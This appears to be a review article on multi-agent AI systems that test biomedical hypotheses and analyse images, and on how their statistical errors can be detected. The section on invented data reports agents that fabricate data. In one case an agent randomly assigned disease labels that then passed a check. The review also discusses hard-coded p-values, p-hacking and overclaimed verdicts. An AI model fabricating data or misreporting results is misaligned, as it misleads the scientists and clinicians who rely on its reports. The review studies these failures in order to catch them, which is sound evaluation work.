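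Human researchers also tend to adjust for every factor at once. Smit and colleagues cite a review of observational studies of multiple risk factors in which about seven in ten studies did so. Stoffl and colleagues call the agents' error the "Table 2 fallacy", which is a slightly loose use of the term. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines the fallacy as reading all the coefficients of one model as comparable effects. The agents interpreted only one coefficient, which was the wrong one for their question.

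Adjusting for a mediator can also create or exaggerate an effect. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, women with more education had a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher than that of other women. Adjusting for smoking raised the difference to 13 points. Education reduced smoking in the simulation, which partly offset its other effects on risk, and the adjustment removed this offset. The adjustments behind a "supported" label therefore need as much checking as those behind a "refuted" one.

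In the IDH runs, the grade term appears in both the plan and the script. Recognising this mistake takes some knowledge of gliomas, and a statistician without it might well approve of the adjustment. Stoffl and colleagues write that a domain expert could identify the cause immediately, which is plausible, though they didn't test it with any readers. A single model that wrote a script would leave the same formula in it, contrary to their claim that a single model would leave no such trail.

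They propose that agents draw a causal diagram before choosing covariates. Recent models have part of the skill this requires. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, gave twelve agents short stories about causes and effects, along with data. All twelve recovered the diagram from the story almost perfectly. On the harder of two exams, accuracy on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, such as deciding whether the data can answer a causal question, ranged from 47% for Gemma 4 26B to 90% for GPT-6 Astra. But the stories stated what influences what, while an agent planning a tumour study has to know this already or look it up.

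### A good run that was hard to repeat

The hypothesis about the MGMT gene failed in a less consistent way. It states that patients with grade 4 glioblastoma live longer if the gene is methylated (chemically silenced), after adjustment for age and extent of surgery. Stoffl and colleagues showcase a frontier run on this hypothesis.

The agents chose a Cox model, which estimates how each variable multiplies the death rate. Among 378 patients, 217 of whom had died, the hazard ratio for methylation was 0.712 (95% interval 0.532 to 0.954, p = 0.023). Patients with a methylated gene had a death rate about 29% lower than patients without one. These figures are consistent. The interval implies a standard error of 0.149 for the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and ln(0.712) / 0.149 = −2.28, which gives p = 0.023.

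The output reports 54.25 deaths per variable, which with 217 deaths means the model had four variables. These were probably methylation, age and two for surgery, while the reference analysis uses only one for surgery. The difference is harmless here, but the phrase "extent of resection" in a plan allows either coding.

The benchmark would not detect one possible error in this run. The analysis includes all grade 4 tumours, and some of these have an IDH mutation and no longer count as glioblastomas. Patients with the mutation live longer. If their tumours are also methylated more often, IDH status is a confounder, and the analysis attributes part of its effect on survival to methylation. The reference analysis uses the same patients and the same kinds of adjustment, so its result would match the agents' result.

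The showcase was not typical even for the frontier team. Over ten runs on this hypothesis, the team's most common verdict was the correct YES, but its most common evidence label was "invalid". The local team did much worse when Stoffl and colleagues ran it 100 times:

| | Heart: lower ejection fraction | Brain: MGMT and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 95 | 68 |
| Correct verdicts | 100% | 37.7% |
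| Correct evidence labels | 95% | 20% |
| Middle half of effect sizes | −6.26 to −1.00 | 0.71 to 1.24 (hazard ratio) |
| Median running time | 3.6 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

The 37.7% appears to be 26 correct verdicts out of 69, although the paper counts only 68 successful runs. Stoffl and colleagues note that the majority verdict was still correct. The correct verdict, YES, was the most common but not a majority, since the other 43 verdicts were NO or INCONCLUSIVE. The median p-value was 0.050, and a quarter of the successful runs had p-values of 0.70 or more.

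Stoffl and colleagues blame three steps: choosing the covariates, restricting the patients to grade 4, and encoding survival. A reader who knows the expected counts can check the last two. A sample of nearly 500 patients instead of 378 would suggest that the agent had included every grade, and 161 deaths instead of 217 would suggest that it had swapped the codes for living and dead patients. The required results fields include the sample size but not the number of deaths, so finding a swap may require reading the script.

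### What it means to pass a phase

For the whole benchmark, Stoffl and colleagues report how many runs passed the programmed checks in each phase.

| Phase | Local runs entering | Passed | Frontier runs entering | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 640 | 97.3% | 640 | 98.0% |
| Segmentation | 604 | 97.8% | 587 | 100% |
| Statistics | 591 | 85.1% | 587 | 95.7% |

Most failures in the frontier team's statistics phase were format errors like the extra predictor. The four runs that adjusted for grade passed every check. Failed checks can explain only about 38 of the frontier team's 177 wrong labels on testable hypotheses. The rest came from runs whose files had passed the checks during the run.

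Stoffl and colleagues call a run verifiable if it reports the test, sample sizes, effect size and p-value, and 86.6% of the frontier team's runs met this standard. A reader can check these items for contradictions, but the coefficient, interval and p-value of the grade-adjusted regression are consistent with one another.

### Invented data

In the statistics phase, the local team failed most often by inventing data, which ended about 52 runs, or 8.8% of those that got that far. A separate scan of the code gives higher rates, 10.9% for the local team and 3.6% for the frontier team. None of the single models exceeded 2.2%. Stoffl and colleagues think VERITAS scores badly here partly because it attempts harder analyses that the single models avoid.

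Failures other than format errors ended only about 0.6% of the frontier team's statistics phases, so most of its runs flagged by the scan must have passed. The scan may have flagged leftover test code that never affected the result, or some invented data may have got through. A reader has to follow the script from the random numbers to the saved p-value to tell which.

*GenoMAS* (2025), which presents a team of agents that analyses gene-expression data, describes a case where invented data did get through. One agent could not read the clinical information for a study of atherosclerosis, so it randomly assigned 40% of the samples to the disease group and linked these labels to the real gene measurements. The file passed a check on the distribution of the labels because a 40:60 split looks quite normal. The agent had recorded the substitution in its notes, so a person reading them would have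 caught it. This happened in only two groups of patients.

Agents seem most likely to invent data when a tool fails quietly. In the experiments of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that made up answers had mostly accepted incomplete or garbled data without trying again. When a call kept failing visibly and agents retried it three or more times, they made up an answer in 7.0% of cases and reported the failure in 82.2%. This supports a VERITAS rule that the coding agent must raise an error if a planned group has no patients, although a group that has lost only eleven patients wouldn't trigger it.

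### Overclaiming and "literal p"

Stoffl and colleagues count an overclaim when the agents answer YES but the fixed rule doesn't label the hypothesis as supported. This happened in 20.0% of the frontier team's YES verdicts and 7.2% of the local team's. A YES with a p-value of 0.05 or more, or with no p-value, occurred at a rate of only 0.4%, so most overclaims must have a cause other than a high or missing p-value, such as statistics that the evaluation software rejected as invalid. The MGMT hypothesis, which usually received both a YES and an "invalid", fits this pattern.

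Another measure, "literal p", cannot be interpreted as published because the main text and the supplement describe it differently. The main text describes it as hard-coding p-values instead of computing them from the data, which would be fabrication. The supplement defines it as code containing the significance threshold of 0.05, which is harmless because the agents have to use that threshold. The rate was 15.0% for the frontier team and 2.4% for the local team. In a single run, a reader can check for fabrication by finding the line that saves the p-value and seeing whether a statistical test produced it.

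### Which errors a reader could find

The errors differ in where they appear and in what someone must know to recognise them.

| Error | Where it appears | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate listed as a predictor | Plan and results file | An automatic format check |
| Random numbers used as measurements | Script | A code scan, then someone who reads Python |
| Patients of the wrong grade included | Sample size, script | The expected number of patients |
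| Living and dead patients swapped | Script, sometimes the logs | The dataset's coding of survival |
| Adjustment for a mediator | Plan and script | Knowledge of the disease |
| Verdict that changes from run to run | Not in any single run | Repeated runs |
| Doubtful diagnoses in the dataset | Not in any run | Information from the dataset's makers |

The last row describes a real problem in the brain-tumour data. *Free water elimination tractometry reveals local and remote white matter alterations* reports that its researchers wrote to the dataset's makers about cases listed as "astrocytoma IDH-wildtype", learned that these tumours had incomplete molecular testing, and excluded them from analyses that depended on the diagnosis. These are probably mostly lower-grade tumours, a group the grade-adjusted comparison relied on heavily. VERITAS takes such labels from the patient table as they are,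 so the uncertainty about these diagnoses doesn't appear in its files.

Repeating a run helps expose errors that vary between runs. For the MGMT hypothesis, a clinician who saw how much the verdicts varied would have reason not to trust any one of them. Repetition would have been misleading for the IDH hypothesis, because all four finished runs made the same adjustment and reached the same wrong verdict.

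## Microscope images, and plots checked by vision models

Reading a script can reveal a wrong formula but usually not a wrong measurement, because a correct script can still process bad numbers. VERITAS's agents have to assume that the heart masks are good enough, and the test with experts' masks provided little evidence of how much the results would improve with better ones. Other systems for images and plots handle this problem differently, and some of their developers measured the size of the errors.

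### How a measurement error reaches the conclusion

Random error makes a real difference harder to detect. Suppose the true ejection fractions in each of two groups have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the software adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3. The variances add, so the measured values have a variance of 36 + 9 = 45. The measurement's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between patients, is 36 / 45 = 0.8.

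The average error is zero, so the difference between the groups stays the same on average. But the spread grows, so Cohen's d falls:

measured d = true d × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.8, a true d of 0.5 shrinks to 0.5 × 0.894 = 0.447. The table shows the consequences for a study with 64 patients per group.

| Reliability | Measured d | Power with 64 per group | Patients per group for a power of 0.80 |
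|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 127 |

Measurement error also affects the VERITAS evidence labels, because their power formula leaves it out. With two groups of 30 and an effect of 0.8, the formula gives a power of 0.86, which is high enough to label a non-significant result "refuted". If that effect is expressed in units of the true spread between patients and the measurement reliability is 0.8, the real power is about 0.78 and the label should be "underpowered".

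Error that is larger in one group is more dangerous because it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose treated and untreated cell cultures both average 100 cells per image, with a standard deviation of 15. The treated cells are dimmer, and the software misses 8% of them, so the measured average for the treated group falls to 92. With 64 images per group, a t-test will be significant about 85% of the time, although the treatment doesn't change the number of cells. Collecting more images makes this false result more likely, and recalculating the statistics won't reveal the error.

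### Agentic-J and the dying cells

Many biologists measure microscope images with Fiji, a free program based on ImageJ. *Agentic-J* (Johanns, Moor and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that turns a request in ordinary language into Fiji scripts. A supervisor agent first writes the scientific goal and the steps into a shared plan called the state ledger. The supervisor gets details such as the pixel size and the number of colour channels, but has no direct access to the raw images. A plugin manager finds suitable Fiji extensions, a coder writes the scripts, a debugger repairs them, and a data analyst does the statistics and plots. At the end, a quality-assurance agent with read-only access to the files grades the project against published checklists for image analysis.

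Everything runs in a sandbox, and each project gets a folder with its scripts, tables, processed images, figures and documentation. The agents also save working code and past errors to use in later projects. This probably makes them more reliable over time, but it also means the same request may produce a different script later.

In the main demonstration, the question was whether the parasite *Leishmania major* multiplies at a different rate in host cells that are dying. The parasites contain a protein that turns from green to red under ultraviolet light, and the biologists use 10 minus the ratio of red to green as an index of multiplication. They had filmed the living cells and then photographed the same spot again after applying TUNEL, a stain that lights up the nuclei of dying cells. They also supplied hand-drawn outlines of 45 parasites. Agentic-J produced the following workflow:

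1. Align the stained image with the last frame of the film. The user looked at an overlay of the two and confirmed that it "looks good".
2. Measure the red and green light in each parasite and subtract the average of three nearby background areas.
3. Find the nuclei and classify each as dying or not, with a standard method that picks the brightness threshold automatically.
4. Assign each parasite to the nucleus that contains it or, failing that, to the nearest one within 50 pixels (about 16 micrometres).
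5. Compare the index between parasites in dying cells and the others.

The agents found a significant difference (p = 0.016), and an expert's classification of the same parasites gave almost the same p-value (0.015). But the agents' workflow assigned only 38 of the 45 parasites to a nucleus. It recognised half of the parasites that the expert placed in dying cells and all of those in other cells, for an overall accuracy of 88.9%. These figures imply that the workflow found five of the ten parasites in dying cells.

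The agents' test therefore compared five parasites with 33, and the close match between the p-values is partly a coincidence. The agents reported an effect size of 0.66 (Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1). If the expert comparison used the same test, a p-value of 0.015 with groups of ten and 35 corresponds to an effect of only about 0.5. Losing half of the smaller group seems to have exaggerated the difference. All 45 parasites also came from one field of view, and the test treats them as independent even if several were in the same host cell.

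The folder gives a biologist a good chance of finding the problem. The final table marks the unassigned parasites, and an image shows which nuclei the workflow counted as dying. The agents also suggested causes, including a distance limit that was too strict. But calculating the 50% also required the expert's labels.

The quality-assurance agent's report is less useful for judging whether the workflow found the dying cells. The agent checked whether the project gives software versions, explains its settings and puts scale bars on its images, which are separate matters. The summary at the top of the report is also unreliable. It counts three of the four recommended workflow items as passed, but the table below marks only two as passed. It gives 4 out of 12 for the minimum image standards, but the tables list 13 items, of which three passed.

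### Well-documented wrong answers

Several of the same researchers later tested whether a well-documented analysis is more likely to be right. In *BIABench*, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 16 tasks from published microscopy studies. Six agent systems, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, each attempted every task three times. An outcome score from 0 to 1 compares the output with the published result. A process score is the share of items on an expert's checklist that a language model judges the saved code, figures and logs to satisfy.

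Agentic-J had the highest process score of the six systems (0.87) and the second-lowest outcome score (0.55). The general coding agent Claude Code had the highest outcome score, 0.65. The comparison is a little unfair to Agentic-J because its developers designed it to work with a biologist, and here it worked alone.

Across 282 runs of the six systems, the correlation between process and outcome was 0.29, and it fell to 0.09 without the runs that had failed almost completely. The correlation was −0.03 for 20 runs that a cell biologist graded by hand, so the language model's grading wasn't the main problem. The biologist gave process scores of 0.74 to 0.82 to the five runs with outcomes below 0.1. With so few runs, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.4. The biologist was also working through a checklist, and might have looked more closely at the masks if asked to judge whether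 the result was right. Even so, a tidy folder with sensible methods is clearly weak evidence that the numbers in it are correct.

Repeating the analysis helped reveal unreliable results. In 40% of the system-task combinations, the outcome score varied by more than 0.2 between identical runs. But on the hardest task, counting small bright spots in three dimensions, no system averaged above 0.05, so repeating the analysis did not produce a good run. Pan and colleagues also gave one system detailed instructions from an expert. With the small model V4-Flash, the instructions raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 but lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42.

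### Choosing a segmentation tool for each image

Tools that mark cells in microscope images tend to work best on images like those they were trained on. *GenCellAgent* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that adapt to new images without retraining any model. A planning agent chooses a tool, an execution agent runs it, and an evaluation agent scores the resulting mask and sends back comments.

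The system chooses between three tools for cells and nuclei by comparing the style of the new image with 62 example images from seven datasets and taking the tool that suits the most similar dataset. It picked the most accurate tool for 87.2% of 4,718 test images. One tool, Cellpose, is the best choice for datasets that make up 62% of these images, so always using it would probably have done fairly well too. The test images came from the same seven datasets as the examples, so this test was easier than one using images from an unfamiliar laboratory.

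If the evaluation agent gives the mask a low score, the system retrieves a similar image with a correct mask and passes both to SegGPT, a model that can imitate an example. When no tool or example exists, one model reads a description of the structure and draws boxes around likely places, and another traces the outlines inside them. The agents revise the description for up to five rounds and keep the highest-scoring mask.

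On unfamiliar structures, the system does much better than the alternatives but still poorly. For the Golgi apparatus, a folded structure inside cells, Yu and colleagues gave it ten example images with correct masks. Its masks had an average overlap with the correct ones (the shared area divided by the combined area) of 0.35, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for models retrained on the same ten images. An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to a Dice score of about 52, far below the 85.5 for heart segmentation in VERITAS. A test based on such masks could easily miss a real difference in size.

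Without a correct mask to compare with, the user depends on the evaluation agent's score. Yu and colleagues checked these scores against each mask's actual overlap with the correct one, which few developers do. The correlation was 0.39 for mitochondria, 0.36 for the endoplasmic reticulum (a network of membranes) and 0.31 for the Golgi apparatus. The agent picked the best of five masks in 39%, 33% and 23% of cases respectively, compared with 20% for guessing. Its choice for the Golgi apparatus was among the best three 54% of the time, slightly below the 60% expected from guessing. A laboratory could use these scores to decide which masks to inspect first, at least for mitochondria, but shouldn't rely on them to certify a mask.

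### How much structure does the job need?

A laboratory with even a few dozen correctly labelled images can measure the error directly. In *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, Wang, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) built a simple agent that uses this measurement. A language model writes code that adjusts the images before an existing tool processes them, and more code that cleans up the output. A program runs the tool with this code on 25 to 100 labelled images and returns the score, and the model tries again.

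They applied this to three tools, for detecting single molecules, outlining cells and outlining spots on the skin. The tools' developers had spent weeks to months writing the expert code. In the table, the first two scores have a maximum of 1. The third adds two measures of overlap, so its maximum is 2.

| Setup | Molecules | Cells | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' code | 0.841 | 0.402 | 0.820 |
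| Simple agent | 0.867 | 0.409 | 0.971 |
| Simple agent shown the experts' code | 0.929 | 0.410 | 0.888 |
| Simple agent with a memory of earlier attempts | 0.889 | 0.416 | 0.943 |
| AIDE, a commercial agent that searches a tree of solutions | 0.872 | 0.414 | 0.971 |
| Simple agent with a smaller language model | 0.805 | 0.397 | 0.918 |

The extra parts did not help consistently. Seeing the experts' code helped greatly with molecules, where one threshold needs an unusual value that the model rarely produced. It hurt with skin images, where many different approaches work. The tree search was no better than the simple agent with a memory on two of the three tasks. This fits the mixed results for agent teams in hypothesis testing. However, the agents here had a reliable score to work towards, which someone testing a new hypothesis doesn't have.

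The scores somewhat overstate the agents' performance. Wang and colleagues picked the 15 solutions that scored best on one set of images, ran them on a separate test set, and reported the highest test score. For molecules, their supplement shows that only 10.5% of the top candidates beat the experts on the test images. If each of 15 solutions independently had that chance, at least one would beat the experts 81% of the time. The gains for skin images are more convincing, since 95.5% of the top candidates beat the experts. For cells, the agent beat the experts in each of four random divisions of the data, but its average score was only slightly higher, at 0.411 compared with 0.408.

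The agent also fitted its code too closely to the labelled images. In the molecule task, a version with an automatic search for the best settings scored 0.733 on the images it could learn from and 0.877 on the test images. Halving the length of the search lowered the first score to 0.718 and raised the second to 0.910. A laboratory that follows this method needs to hold back some labelled images, and for a hypothesis test it should calculate the score separately for each group. An average of 0.9 could mean 0.95 in healthy tissue and 0.85 in diseased tissue, and unequal errors like these create false differences between the groups.

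### A vision model that reads the plots

Checking masks requires someone to look at images. Plots can reveal errors more quickly, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can check every plot during a run. Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*, added such checks to cmbagent, a team of agents developed for cosmology.

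Whenever the coding agents produce a plot, a language model writes a rubric for it from the task description. A Plot Judge agent then compares the plot with the rubric, without seeing the code, and returns either "continue" or "retry". After a "retry", a Plot Debugger agent reads the list of problems and the code and proposes repairs. The coding agents receive the problems and the proposed repairs but not the rubric, and the cycle repeats until the plot passes or a set number of attempts is reached.

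In one example, the agents had to plot how much the temperature of the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation left over from the early universe) varies at different angular scales. According to the rubric, the first peak should be near 220 on the horizontal axis, with a height of about 5,600. In the agents' plot, the peak was near 900 and far too tall. The debugger found that line 29 of the script multiplied the values by a scaling factor that the software had already applied. The agents removed the extra factor, and the next plot passed.

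This works because cosmologists already know what the curve looks like. The same procedure could do harm in a hypothesis test. If the rubric for the heart hypothesis required the patients to have lower ejection fractions, the judge would send back a correct plot that contradicted the hypothesis, and the agents would keep changing the code until the expected difference appeared. A safer rubric would cover only what must be true whatever the result, for example that ejection fractions lie between 0 and 100% and each group has 30 points.

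Gandhi and colleagues use a second mode for open questions, in which an unexpected feature leads to further analysis instead of a correction. If a Plot Scientist agent answers "explore", an Experiment Proposer agent suggests three to five models, including the original. The coding agents fit them all, and the Plot Scientist uses the plots and a measure of fit to choose the best one.

They tested this mode on ten simulated datasets about oscillators, light spectra, epidemics and the microwave background. Each task came with a null hypothesis, such as a spectral line with a single peak, and the agents had to find the better model that had generated the data.

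| System | Tasks solved out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Coding agents alone | 2 to 3 |
| Coding agents with planning and a researcher agent that reads statistics | 4 to 5 |
| Full workflow, judge reads statistics only | 5 |
| Full workflow, judge sees the plots | 7 (GPT-4o) or 8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Seeing the plots helped most when the summary statistics looked acceptable but the curve had the wrong shape. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the visual version solved three tasks that the text version missed, and missed none that the text version solved. With only three disagreements and one run per task, an exact test gives p = 0.25, so the improvement is plausible but far from established. The scores also don't cover the "retry" mode, for which Gandhi and colleagues present a single example.

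A larger gap is that the null hypothesis was false in all ten tasks, so a system that always explored and always rejected the original model would lose no points for it. Negative controls, which are datasets generated by the original model, would show how often a vision model finds an interesting feature in pure noise.

The physics datasets have an advantage over the medical ones because each task supplies the amount of random noise in the data, usually for every point, so the agents can account for it when they fit a model. Segmentation masks normally come without such a figure, and plots can't supply it. A chart of ejection fractions would show an impossible value such as 140%, but not that the masks were slightly too small in one group.

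### Starting after the images

Other teams do not handle images. *Multi-Agent Reasoning for Cardiovascular Imaging Phenotype Analysis* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents MESHAgents, which looks for links between heart measurements, diseases and other characteristics in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Separate software had already calculated the measurements from MRI scans. Six specialist agents, one for each heart chamber and two for parts of the aorta, examine the measurements with statistical tools. They then take turns discussing which measurements matter and which confounders to adjust for. A coordinator ends the discussion when they agree, usually within ten rounds.

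Zhang and colleagues compared the measurements chosen by the agents with those chosen by experts, using each set to predict nine types of disease. The standard measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without the disease. In the closest match among three prediction methods, the agents' choices scored an average of 0.004 lower than the experts', which is practically the same. However, the 38,309 participants used for testing included all 26,893 whose data the agents had used to select the measurements. Another published score, meant to show that the chosen measurements don't overlap, is hard to interpret because the printed formula gives high values to independent measurements, but Zhang and colleagues treat low values as better.

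The transcripts show why the agents preferred one measurement to another. They contain no segmentation masks, and Zhang and colleagues report no segmentation error, so a reader who doubts a volume has to get the scan from UK Biobank. *CPAgents* (2026) describes a related system that combines heart measurements from the same study into new ones. It has a verifier agent and checks whether the statistical links are robust, but a link caused by a consistent measurement error could pass these checks.

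The size of the study makes this more important. With 38,309 people, the study has enough statistical power that random error matters less. But if 1,000 of them have a disease, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations from the rest is enough to be statistically significant. If the software marks the ventricle slightly less accurately in people with obesity, for example, any disease more common among them could appear to be linked to heart size.

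## Controlling false positives: POPPER and a dementia research system

Accurate measurements don't help much if an agent can keep designing tests until one succeeds. To show that a gene regulates a protein, an agent could look at tissues, cell types, genetic variants or published interactions, and could analyze each in several ways. Even if the hypothesis is false, one of these tests will probably succeed eventually. If the agent reports only that test, a reader can't tell that earlier ones failed.

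VERITAS limits this by fixing one test in the plan. That suits a hypothesis with an obvious measurement, such as a lower ejection fraction. But "Gene X regulates protein Y" has no single obvious test, and several pieces of indirect evidence may be better than one. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, which lets agents run several different tests but keeps a running total in which every unsuccessful test counts against the hypothesis.

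### How a run works

One of the published hypotheses is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER breaks this into smaller questions:

1. A design agent proposes something that should follow from the hypothesis, along with a null hypothesis for it. The agent sees descriptions of the available tables and the p-values of earlier tests, but not the data. It criticises and revises its own proposal.
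2. A relevance checker, which is another language model prompt, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1. In one published run, proposals with 0.8 passed and a proposal with 0.6 failed.
3. An execution agent writes and runs Python code until it has a single p-value.
4. A formula converts the p-value into an e-value, and POPPER multiplies the running total by it.
5. If the total reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false positive, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise the design agent proposes another test, until the budget runs out.

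Huang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the total has to reach 10. They allowed three or five tests, depending on the benchmark.

The system takes its name from Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. The name is slightly misleading, because no result in a POPPER run can refute the hypothesis. Each test either adds evidence against the null hypothesis (that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2) or adds none.

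The instructions for POPPER's final summary require the answer "False" whenever the total stays too low, even if the model's own assessment is that the hypothesis is true. POPPER missed about four in ten true hypotheses in its own evaluation, so "False" should be read as "not shown". VERITAS labels such cases "underpowered".

### Turning p-values into e-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER calculates it as

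e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

The published example is consistent with κ = 0.5, which simplifies the formula to e = 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.25 gives 1. A p-value above 0.25 lowers the total by at most half.

If the null hypothesis is true and the test is valid, the p-value is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected e-value is therefore the average of the formula over that range:

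∫₀¹ κ p^(κ−1) dp = [p^κ]₀¹ = 1

Some valid tests give p-values that tend to be too high, and their expected e-value is below 1, which does no harm.

A gambling comparison explains why POPPER can multiply these numbers and stop whenever it likes. Imagine starting with £1 and betting everything, again and again, on games that are fair or worse. After i games the money is

E_i = e₁ × e₂ × … × e_i

Given the results so far, the expected amount after the next game is E_(i−1) times the expected e_i, which is at most E_(i−1). The gambler may choose each game based on earlier results and may leave at any point. As long as the gambler can't see the next result, the expected amount on leaving is still at most £1.

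The last step is Markov's inequality. If the average is at most 1 and no value is negative, no more than one run in ten can finish with 10 or more, since those runs alone would otherwise push the average above 1. In general,

P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

Ordinary methods for combining p-values don't allow this freedom. Fisher's combined test, for example, adds up the logarithms of the p-values and is valid only if the tests are independent and their number is fixed in advance.

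This freedom makes the threshold for a single test stricter. The test must give p ≤ 0.0025 to reach a total of 10, while an ordinary test at the same α would need only p ≤ 0.1. With equal p-values, two tests need 0.025 each, three need 0.054 and five need 0.099. POPPER therefore works best when a hypothesis has several consequences that are detectable in the data.

### The ZAP70 run

The ZAP70 run took four rounds.

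| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein physically interact with proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70 activity correlate with the activity of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that affect ZAP70 activity also affect the pathway? | test failed | – | – |
| 4 | Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.78 |

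The first two totals are easy to reproduce, since 0.5 × 5.33 = 2.67. But multiplying 2.67 by 23.06 gives about 61.5, twice the published 30.78. The published figure fits only if the failed test was counted as p = 1, which would halve the total.

Huang and colleagues describe the method differently. They write that POPPER records a test it can't complete as a failed attempt and moves on, and their pseudocode adds only successful tests to the evidence. Under that rule the total would be 61.5. POPPER accepts the hypothesis either way, since both totals are above 10.

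Counting a failure as p = 1 is safer than leaving it out. This gives the failed test an e-value of 0.5, the lowest a completed test can have, so it can't look better than it would have if completed. Leaving failures out is safe only if tests fail for reasons unrelated to their results. If an agent abandoned every test that would have given p > 0.5, and POPPER ignored those tests, the expected e-value would rise from 1 to 1.21.

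Whether to count the failure would have mattered if the second test had been missing. The other three rounds give 0.5 × 0.5 × 23.06 = 5.8 with the failure counted, which is below the threshold, and 11.5 without it, which is above. The second test is the most doubtful of the four.

### Does the implication hold?

The mathematical guarantee depends on three assumptions. The first is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of each test is also true. For ZAP70, this means that if the gene doesn't regulate interleukin-2, its activity must not correlate with the activity of the pathway's genes.

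That is wrong for many genes. A tissue sample with a lot of immune cells will show high activity of most genes that immune cells use, whether or not one regulates another. A gene could therefore correlate strongly with a pathway it has no influence on. The p-value would be correct and the correlation real, but they would be weak evidence that the gene regulates the pathway.

POPPER relies on language models to detect this. In a run on another gene, GRAP2, the design agent assessed whether a correlation would be absent if GRAP2 didn't regulate interleukin-2. It concluded that there would be no "biology-driven correlation" and kept the test. The relevance checker scored the test 0.8, while acknowledging that correlation doesn't prove causation.

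The checker's instructions are part of the problem. They cover how relevant a test is, how strong its evidence would be and whether it has a clear link to a mechanism, but omit whether the test could succeed when the main hypothesis is false. The checker then rejected a comparison of GRAP2 activity in tissues with high and low interleukin-2 because it would show only an association, even though the correlation the checker had just accepted also showed only an association.

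Three of the researchers also rated a sample of 90 proposals with the checker's scoring guide. Their ratings correlated moderately with the checker's (0.55), and they rated 77% as strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker. Because the researchers and the checker used the same guide, even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the implications were sound.

A reader of the log can do better by asking, for each successful test, what else could have produced the result. This requires some knowledge of biology but no programming.

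### New evidence or the same evidence again?

The second assumption is that each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, even given the earlier data. It holds if every test uses fresh data and the agents choose each test without knowing its data.

POPPER's control of false positives fails when tests reuse data. The correlation test for GRAP2 gave p = 0.031, or an e-value of 2.84. If POPPER repeated that test on the same table, the combined e-value would reach 8.1 after the second test and 22.9 after the third, and POPPER would accept the hypothesis based on one unremarkable result. The design agent's instructions forbid redundant tests, but a test with new wording can still depend on the same numbers. The next GRAP2 test to pass the checker looked for tissues where interleukin-2 is active and GRAP2 is not, using the same two genes in the same table. The four ZAP70 tests are better in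 this respect because they use different kinds of data.

The models may also have learned about the data during training. Huang and colleagues assume that training was independent of the datasets, and they hide the data from the design agent. But the tables come from well-known public sources, such as the GTEx collection of gene activity in human tissues, and many papers describe their contents. A model that learned a correlation in training can propose a test for it without opening the table, so hiding the data doesn't ensure that tests are chosen independently of their results.

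The execution agent may also check a test's assumptions and refine its approach after seeing the result. This is often good practice, but POPPER counts only the final p-value. If an agent tried three independent analyses and kept the lowest p-value, the expected e-value would be 1.6. Over five tests the expected product would be 1.6⁵ = 10.5, and the guarantee would be worthless. Huang and colleagues used the model o1 to classify 128 failed runs and reported no signs of such p-hacking. A particular run can be checked by counting the p-values in the execution log as well as those in the summary.

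The third assumption is that the decision to stop depends only on results so far. POPPER's stopping rule satisfies this, since it uses only the running total and the budget. A user can still violate the assumption by rerunning the system after a disappointing result and reporting only the successful run.

### Error rates on shuffled data

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues used negative controls, hypotheses that are false by design. They shuffled the columns of each dataset, which breaks the links between variables, and counted how often POPPER still accepted a hypothesis. To measure power, they used the original data and hypotheses with independent support. DiscoveryBench supplied 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields. Two other sets, with 20 true hypotheses each, concern genes that regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. Experiments that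 switched genes on and off across the genome had identified these genes.

The table gives the results in percent, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the model.

| System | False positives: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| POPPER without relevance checker | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 89.7 | 71.7 |
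| POPPER with Fisher's combined test | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Single coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

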